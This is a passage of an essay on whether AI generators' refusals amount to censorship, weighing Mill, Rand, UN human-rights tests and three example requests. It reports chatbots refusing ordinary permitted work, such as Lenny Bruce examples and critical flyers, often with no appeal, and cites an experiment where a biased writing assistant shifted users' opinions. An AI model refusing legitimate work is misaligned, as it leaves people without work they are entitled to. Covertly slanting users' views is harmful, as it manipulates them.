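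The disagreement is partly about what to call a refusal, but people draw practical conclusions from the label. Those who call it censorship usually want it stopped, while those who call it a product decision will tell the director to try another product.

### Why some people call it censorship

Defenders of the wider use of the word "censorship" care more about a developer's power than about its motives. John Stuart Mill anticipated them in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that social pressure can be worse than many kinds of political oppression because "it leaves fewer means of escape". Mill had in mind neighbours and public opinion, but a few widely used generators could also leave a writer with few alternatives.

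Whether a developer's restriction counts as censorship depends first on how much people create through generators. Jacob Mchangama, who runs The Future of Free Speech, made this point in an early 2024 essay for TIME, when Microsoft and Google were adding AI to search, email and word processing. He conceded that people could still use Word and Gmail to write and send things that a chatbot would refuse to write, but he feared a future word processor that would block any subject its AI classified as harmful. For now, his argument is stronger for pictures and video than for text, because far more people can write a sentence than can paint a battlefield.

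A few developers also supply the models inside many other products. The Oversight Board points out that one model may run both a bank's customer service tool and an independent company's creative writing app. The app's maker can add restrictions, but may find it much harder to remove those the developer has trained into the model. This makes refusals more alike. Suppose that a writer tries five apps and each has a 30% chance of refusing her flyer. If the apps decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is

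0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2%.

If all five use the same model, and it treats the request the same way every time, the chance is 30%.

A refusal also comes before the work exists. Caroline De Cock, a policy consultant, argues in Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought* that refusing a request limits thought as well as speech, because talking to a chatbot in private is like jotting ideas in a notebook. She would accept stricter rules for public posts. The notebook comparison works well for a writer exploring an unpleasant character but badly for a fake nude, because the man on the train can make one in private and then send it to everyone the woman knows.

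Finally, users often can't see the rule or appeal against its use, and most of the 14 generators offered no appeal. *Speech in the Machine*, a 2023 paper from the writers' organisation PEN America, warns that rules for chatbots can restrict too much, either deliberately or by accident. A developer trying to prevent hateful output might suppress a viewpoint. The Oversight Board's "censorship-by-proxy" likewise doesn't require intent. Leaving out intent makes sense if the concern is what people can say, but it can make a badly tuned filter sound deliberate.

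### Why others keep the word for governments

The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand took the opposing view in her essay *Man's Rights* (1963), writing that "no private action is censorship." She reasoned that only a government can silence a person or suppress a publication by force.

One of Mchangama's own examples supports her argument. ChatGPT and Gemini praised the comedian Lenny Bruce for challenging the limits of free speech, but refused to give examples of the jokes that did so. This was silly, but a student whom ChatGPT refused in 2024 could look for Bruce's routines on YouTube. The authorities arrested Bruce for those routines, and a court convicted him of obscenity. Calling both the refusal and the arrest censorship makes the arrest sound less serious than it was.

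Companies and the people who run them also have a claim to choose what they help to make. A publisher who rejects a novel hasn't censored it. An anonymous reader made this point in a comment below De Cock's essay, calling a company's ability to choose its own speech a core part of free speech. Defenders of the wider definition can reply that a general-purpose generator is more like a word processor than a publisher, since its name doesn't appear on each work. But a generator falls between the two because, unlike a word processor, it composes the sentences.

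A user whose request is refused can still make the work himself. A protest flyer needs only a pen and ten minutes, but a battle scene may need actors, a make-up artist and a field. Drawing by hand is also a poor alternative for someone who can't hold a pencil, and PEN America notes that AI tools can help people with disabilities express themselves.

Rival generators are a better answer. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the critical flyers that other models refused, and a user with a good computer can run an open-weight model. The usual reply is that the market is too concentrated for these alternatives to be enough. CADE Project's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power* summarises a June 2026 report by Irene Khan, then the UN's expert on free expression, who worried that a few platforms and AI companies control too much information.

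Governments can respond to market concentration with competition law, which would give the director more choices without anyone having to decide whether the first refusal was censorship. But more competitors won't help him much if they all depend on the same risk-averse payment companies and app stores.

Rand's definition is harder to apply when the state pressures a developer. If an official threatens a developer and its generator stops writing jokes about him, the official has censored the jokes through the developer. Rand's followers could accept that, but outsiders often can't tell whether a threat occurred, and state and corporate power may not stay separate. Dawn's *Freedom of expression ‘shrinking dangerously’* (2026) reports that Khan also warned of an ongoing conflation of state and corporate interests.

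Private censorship seems best treated as a matter of degree. If one developer blocks images of severed limbs but a good rival generator allows them, the block isn't censorship in any useful sense. If the developers of every generator good enough for a film blocked them and wouldn't say why, the word would fit fairly well, even though nobody had gone to prison.

### The human-rights test

Human-rights law offers a way to judge a restriction without first agreeing on what to call it. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart ideas of all kinds. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) is the standard guide to the article. A state that restricts expression has to meet three conditions:

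1. **A clear rule.** The law must be public and precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and must not give officials unlimited discretion.
2. **A legitimate aim.** The only permitted aims are respect for the rights or reputations of others and the protection of national security, public order, public health or public morals.
3. **Necessity and proportion.** The restriction must work, must be the least intrusive measure that would work, and must not cost more than the interest it protects is worth.

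The state must show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". Governments still endorse these conditions, at least formally. In July 2026 the UN Human Rights Council unanimously adopted a resolution that repeats them, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution*.

The Covenant binds the states that have joined it. They must also, to some extent, protect people's expression from interference by private companies. Companies aren't parties to the treaty, so OpenAI can't breach Article 19 by refusing a prompt.

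Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), companies of every size should avoid infringing people's rights, look for harm that their products may do, and deal with the harm they find. This responsibility goes beyond obeying national law. But the principles create no new legal obligations and keep this responsibility separate from legal liability, so a user can cite them to a developer but can't sue under them.

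Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues applied the test to eight developers' rules about hate speech, treating a detailed public policy as equivalent to a law. xAI had no such rule. Of the other seven, only Mistral AI said precisely which groups its rule protected, and none explained which legitimate aim the rule served. The researchers rather generously credited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with considering necessity because these companies had published work on reducing needless refusals.

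The test doesn't fit companies perfectly. Its list of aims leaves out saving money and keeping advertisers happy, which are common business reasons for content rules. A company that makes only birthday cards would, absurdly, fail the test if it had to justify refusing horror as a state must. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept that companies may shape their services, and limit their analysis to general-purpose models largely for this reason. They also admit that nobody knows exactly how the standards should apply to private conversations with a chatbot.

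Doing well on free speech doesn't guarantee respect for other rights either. The same researchers ranked the models by "free-speech culture" in October 2025, and Grok 4 came first with 65% of the possible points. About two months later, requests to undress people with Grok surged. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, since it covered text and written policies, but it would have given the woman on the train little information about that risk.

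### Three requests

The man on the train wants a picture of a stranger without her clothes. A developer can write a clear rule against this, and the rule protects her privacy, which the Covenant also guarantees. Milder measures, such as a label or removal after publication, wouldn't undo the humiliation. The restriction is easy to justify, whether a state or a developer imposes it. Under the Guiding Principles, states must also protect people from human rights abuse by businesses, so a government that let nudification services operate freely could be failing in its duty.

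People who accept the test can still disagree about what it permits. The Committee wants judgements of proportion to consider how a work spreads. The law in England and Wales allows a prison sentence even for a man who never shows the picture to anyone, and someone who applies the test strictly might doubt that this is proportionate. Another would reply that the woman in the picture never agreed to it, and that he can share it whenever he likes. They may also disagree about whether a filter should block all such edits, including people's edits of their own photographs.

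The director's battle scene is a clear case only if a government forbids it. The Covenant protects art, including work that many people find deeply offensive. A state could defend a ban on grounds of public morals, but the Committee requires such limits to rest on principles that don't come from a single tradition. Age limits and warnings would protect children while letting adults watch, so a complete ban on fictional gore would almost certainly violate the Covenant.

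If a developer refuses the scene, some people who accept the test will say that the developer may choose its genre, as a film studio does. Others will expect the developer of a general-purpose generator to justify excluding a whole kind of art. The developer could answer that a realistic picture of severed limbs might be passed off online as evidence of a massacre in a real war. This worry is legitimate, but it supports watermarks and a ban on deceptive use better than it supports a ban on horror. Both sides should at least agree that the rule must be clear, and Runway's exclusion of gore "without context" is unclear.

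In the third request, a demonstrator wants a flyer against the king of Thailand, whom Thai law protects from insult. Thailand has joined the Covenant, so the test applies directly. The Committee considers heads of state legitimate targets of criticism and has expressed concern about laws against insulting monarchs. Even a clearly worded law of this kind would fail the test, because protecting the king's dignity isn't a good enough reason to punish political speech. The answer would be different for a flyer urging people to attack him, because preventing violence is a legitimate aim.

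The developer's position is more awkward because the Guiding Principles expect companies to obey applicable laws and respect human rights, and here it can't fully do both. According to the Oversight Board, Principle 23 tells companies in this position to "seek ways to honor" human rights. It doesn't specify what a developer should do if its staff in Bangkok could face arrest. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the developer should leave Thailand or block the flyer there and keep a useful service running for everyone else.

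Neither would have reason to refuse the demonstrator in Brisbane, where Thai law doesn't apply. For users in Thailand, a warning would be less intrusive than a refusal. Many developers' terms also require users to obey local law, so they indirectly forbid the flyer in Thailand even if the model would write it.

### Whose speech a generated work is

All three requests raise the question of who would be speaking. In *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguished the interests of participants, who want to communicate; audiences, who want access to ideas; and bystanders, who bear the side effects. With a generated work, the user, the developer and perhaps the system could each count as a participant.

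The AI system itself has the weakest claim to being censored. In October 2025, free-speech experts appointed by the UN, OSCE, OAS and ACHPR rejected such a claim in their *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*, affirming that "human rights cannot be claimed by artificial intelligence". A company may also treat its system as a separate person to avoid responsibility. After a chatbot gave a passenger false information about a discount, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) describes the case. If an AI system turned out to have interests of its own, the question would deserve another look, but someone would still have to compensate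 people in the passenger's position.

Even if an AI system has no rights, its output may still be protected speech. The law professors Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the US Constitution should protect the output because of people's rights, mainly users' rights to speak and to listen and, to a lesser extent, developers' rights. Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that nobody with speech rights communicates through the output, because neither the developer nor the user chose its content.

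Salib's argument is persuasive when someone types "write me a funny poem" and receives a joke that neither she nor the developer expected. It is much weaker for the flyer, because the demonstrator chooses the target and the message, reads the draft and hands it out under his own name. People have long expressed themselves with posters that someone else wrote. The demonstrator's claim to be expressing himself is stronger when he gives more detailed instructions, and stronger still when he adopts the result as his own.

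The developer's claim is strongest for its general choices, such as a polite tone or a refusal to write propaganda. It is weaker for a particular sentence that no employee has seen. Developers are also in an awkward position if they call the output their own speech when a government wants to regulate it, but hold the user responsible when it does harm. Experts interviewed by Index on Censorship disagree about who is responsible for harmful output. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, doubts that engineers can be liable for text that depends so heavily on the user's prompt. Tanya Goodin, who runs an ethics advisory firm, thinks developers must take responsibility because they build the chatbot and choose its training data. Both have a point, and the answer probably depends on whether the user tricked the generator or asked it an innocent question.

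The Covenant protects the right to receive ideas as well as to express them, so the people who would have read the refused flyer lose something too. Users are also an audience for the model's own suggestions. PEN America cites an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that was biased for or against it. They were twice as likely as people without the assistant to write a paragraph that agreed with its bias, and significantly more likely to say they held that opinion. A slanted answer can therefore affect a person's views more than an open refusal, which leaves her to write the paragraph herself.

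If both the user and the developer have speech interests, a law that forced developers to fulfil every lawful request would protect the user's by overriding the developer's. Requiring clear rules, honest notices of refusal and a working appeal would be less intrusive. The Joint Declaration calls on companies to let users appeal content decisions, with a specific time limit and human oversight for difficult cases. For a generator, that could mean having people review refused requests for political writing as well as account suspensions.

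The woman on the train is a bystander in Scanlon's sense. She didn't write the prompt, she isn't the intended audience, and she has no contract with the developer. A debate about whose speech the picture is can easily leave her out, although she has the most at stake.
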